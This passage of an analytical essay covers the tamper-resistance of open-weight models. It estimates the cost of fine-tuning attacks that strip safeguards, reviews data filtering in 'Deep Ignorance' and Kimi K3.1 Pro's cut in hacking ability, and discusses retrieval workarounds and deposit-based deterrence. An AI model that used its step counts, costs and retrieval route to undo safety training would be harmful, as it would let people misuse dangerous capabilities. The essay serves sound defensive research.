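| 1,000,000 | $150.20 | $2.20 |

With a hundred users, the two attacks cost about the same. With a million, the console attack still costs each owner $150, which may make buying games more attractive. Making the research behind the model attack ten times as expensive would add only $1.80 to its average cost per user if a million people used it.

A console maker can therefore get lasting protection by raising $c$, for example by making owners solder parts onto a circuit board. Someone who releases weights has almost no influence over $c$. Running the largest models does require an expensive computer, but honest users need the same one.

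The average also doesn't show how unevenly the cost is split. The person who unlocks the model pays the whole $200,000 and everyone else pays $2, so the defence fails if anyone is willing to spend that much and publish the result. A government or criminal group might spend it and keep the copy private, while hobbyists might do the work for recognition.

People already share altered models in this way. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They also report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Model-hosting sites such as Hugging Face can struggle to find and remove models that break their rules.

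### Old copies stay as they are

When someone breaks a protected program, its maker can change the protection and move customers to a new version. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a better-protected version, but nobody has to switch to it.

The developer also has to choose a defence before release, while attackers can use any method that researchers discover later. ArrowCloak, the scheme for scrambling weights, looked strong in its designers' tests in 2025, but another team broke it a year later. If a company had relied on it for a public release, attackers could have unscrambled the downloaded files from then on.

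Unlocked models lose some of their value as better ones appear, so a developer can benefit from protecting each new generation more strongly than the last, as Microsoft did with its consoles. But an old model's knowledge of how to cause harm remains usable after a better model comes out, and attackers who find the new model too hard to unlock can keep using the old one.

### What the training steps cost

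Developers of trained-in safeguards such as TAR usually measure the delay in training steps. Casper and colleagues note that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers test the same defences, the best withstand only several hundred steps, and some withstand far fewer. In retests by Rosati and colleagues, eight of the defences lasted between 20 and 66 steps on average at the highest learning rate.

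Casper and colleagues say that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The amount of work in a step depends on the size of the model and on how much text the trainer uses each time. *Deep Ignorance* gives enough detail for a rough check. About 10,000 steps on a model with 6.9 billion weights took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or about six seconds a step. The table assumes that renting each processor costs $4 an hour.

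| Training steps | Time on two H200s | Cost at the assumed price |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 31 minutes | $4 |
| 3,000 | 5 hours | $41 |
| 10,000 | 17 hours | $136 |

The best independently tested defences thus add a few dollars to the cost of an attack on a model of this size. An attacker may have to try many settings, but TamperBench tried 40 for each model and attack, and 40 runs of 300 steps each would cost only about $160. A model ten times as large would need roughly ten times as much computing.

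These prices leave out the attacker's skill and training data. Removing refusals takes only a few examples of ordinary prose, so getting data is unlikely to delay an attacker. Teaching a model a specialised subject takes much more data. The attack in the table used 305 million word fragments of scientific text, from a collection that researchers have to apply to use. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether the difficulty of getting such data is a meaningful obstacle.

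### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Attacks on safety training need little fine-tuning, largely because the model already has the ability the attacker wants. *Deep Ignorance* quotes a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" over them, and a little more fine-tuning can bring a hidden ability back. If a developer keeps the relevant text out of the training data, the model lacks the ability, and the attacker has to teach it the subject.

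Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch. Each learned from 550 billion word fragments. The last 50 billion came from a final phase with more instructional and specialist material. The researchers wanted to remove text that conveyed knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and they built a filter with two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms from a list, which another AI model compiled from 24,453 papers on the subject. About 92 percent of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data.
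2. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and decides which to remove.

The word search takes little computing and leaves only about one document in twelve for the slower second stage. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train a model. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search had flagged, which was 8.4 percent of the main training data and 9.4 percent of the data for the final phase. Many of these were harmless documents about biology.

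The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests unrelated to biology. The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with the WMDP biosecurity questions, but found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of the standard multiple-choice test right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, leaving 868. They also gave a separate test in which the model never saw the choices together, and the filtered models scored no better than chance on it.

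They then fine-tuned the models on the 305 million fragments of biology text, twice by adjusting every weight and twice with LoRA. After 10,000 steps, the filtered models still had much less of the dangerous knowledge than the unfiltered one. The researchers estimated that filtering gave more than ten times the resistance of the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back, so an honest user could adapt a filtered model without accidentally removing its protection. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a finished model to scramble its intermediate values on dangerous subjects.

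The type of training matters, however. In experiments by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, a few hundred steps of training directly on biosecurity questions raised a filtered model's score well above chance, though some of that score may reflect skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology. In the *Deep Ignorance* tests, altering a filtered model's intermediate values also raised its multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount, but not when the model could not compare the answer choices.

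The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also small and fairly weak. The researchers stopped training the unfiltered model when it reached about 50 percent on the standard biosecurity test, and none of the models had been trained to work as a chatbot. A larger model might infer more from the harmless text that a filter leaves in. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

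Casper and colleagues also cite a study by Wallace and colleagues that found data filtering ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. Casper's group suspects that the outcome depends on how a developer filters the data, but companies often do not publish how much they removed, so outsiders cannot easily tell why one attempt worked and another failed.

Filtering seems to work best for whole fields of science or engineering. According to Casper and colleagues, it has not produced durable safeguards for narrow scientific topics or for general tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. A developer can use it to keep knowledge of a subject out of a model but still has to protect the model's refusals another way. The developer also has to decide what to remove before the longest and most expensive stage of training, and may have to start training again if the filter missed too much.

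### Looking up what the model lacks

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions written from summaries of biology papers, each asked with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. An attacker could therefore connect such a model to a search tool or a collection of papers instead of retraining it.

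Circuit breaking helped here, because it made models worse at using the summaries. Combining it with filtering also improved protection against some other attacks. But none of the defences, alone or together, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summaries.

Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who can connect a model to a search tool can also search for themselves, so the model may add little. How much it adds depends on whether a model that lacks knowledge of a subject is worse at finding and combining sources about it. Human experts search their own fields better than beginners do, and the same may be true of models, but the researchers know of no direct test on large models.

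### Hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of Kimi K3 and one of the most capable open-weight models. The company said it had used a form of data filtering to remove material related to cyberattacks before releasing the weights. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued. Moonshot had not set out to teach it this skill, which came from security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning.

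Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux operating system. The model had three attempts per task to produce a working attack in a controlled environment. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent.

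The cuts therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the model still succeeds about four times out of five. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 33.3 percent on the same test, while DeepSeek's open-weight model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent. The new model is much better at hacking than its predecessor, but an attacker who wanted the strongest open-weight model on this test would have chosen DeepSeek's.

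*Deep Ignorance* trained a new model from scratch on filtered data, whereas Moonshot AI built Kimi K3.1 Pro from an existing model. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining, so it probably retains anything K3 learned about security in pretraining. Hacking is also harder to separate from useful skills than knowledge of biological viruses is, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as fixing it.

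The published results compare the two versions as Moonshot trained them, so they don't measure how well the cuts resist tampering. Neither Constantin nor Maier mentions any test of whether fine-tuning would restore the missing 9.5 points. Since the released model kept its general programming ability, there is little reason to expect much resistance.

Moonshot justifies the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with models that are already available. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company aims not to publish weights that extend the limits of AI hacking. It says that some closed models released at least three months earlier are still ahead of K3.1 Pro. It also argues that open weights help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review. Tse and colleagues recommended the same kind of comparison with available models. But a closed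 model's owner can watch for misuse and close accounts, so a slightly less capable open-weight model could still add to the risk.

### Penalties after the break

A model's owner can also try to deter people from breaking the rules by penalising them afterwards. Cheng and colleagues do this with fingerprints and deposits in OML 1.0, the working version of their scheme for controlling models that run on other people's machines. A fingerprint is a secret prompt that the owner has trained the model to answer in an unusual way. If an online service gives that answer, it is probably running the owner's model, and the owner can check whether it has a licence. Licensed users put down a deposit, which they lose if the owner catches them breaking the terms.

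If $q$ is the chance of getting caught, $D$ the deposit and $G$ the gain from cheating, a user who cares only about money has a reason to comply when

$$qD > G$$

Suppose a company could gain $40,000 by serving customers without paying and has an 80 percent chance of getting caught. The deposit then has to be more than $50,000. Cheng and colleagues call the result "next-day security", because the penalty follows the violation instead of preventing it. The method barely adds to the model's running time, because it doesn't have to check each request.

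The deposit works well for lost revenue because it can cover the missing fees whether the owner discovers unpaid use a day or a month later. Cheng and colleagues say safety is different, because an owner can enforce payment afterwards but has to block harmful answers before the model produces them.

The owner also needs someone to collect the penalty from. A person who downloads a leaked copy has not signed a licence or paid a deposit, and if they run it at home, the owner has no service to test. Losing a deposit is also unlikely to deter someone planning a serious crime. The scheme could still discourage a licensed company from openly offering an unlocked model, because the company's service is easy to test and it has money at stake. But if a licensee leaks the weights, taking its deposit does not recover the copies.
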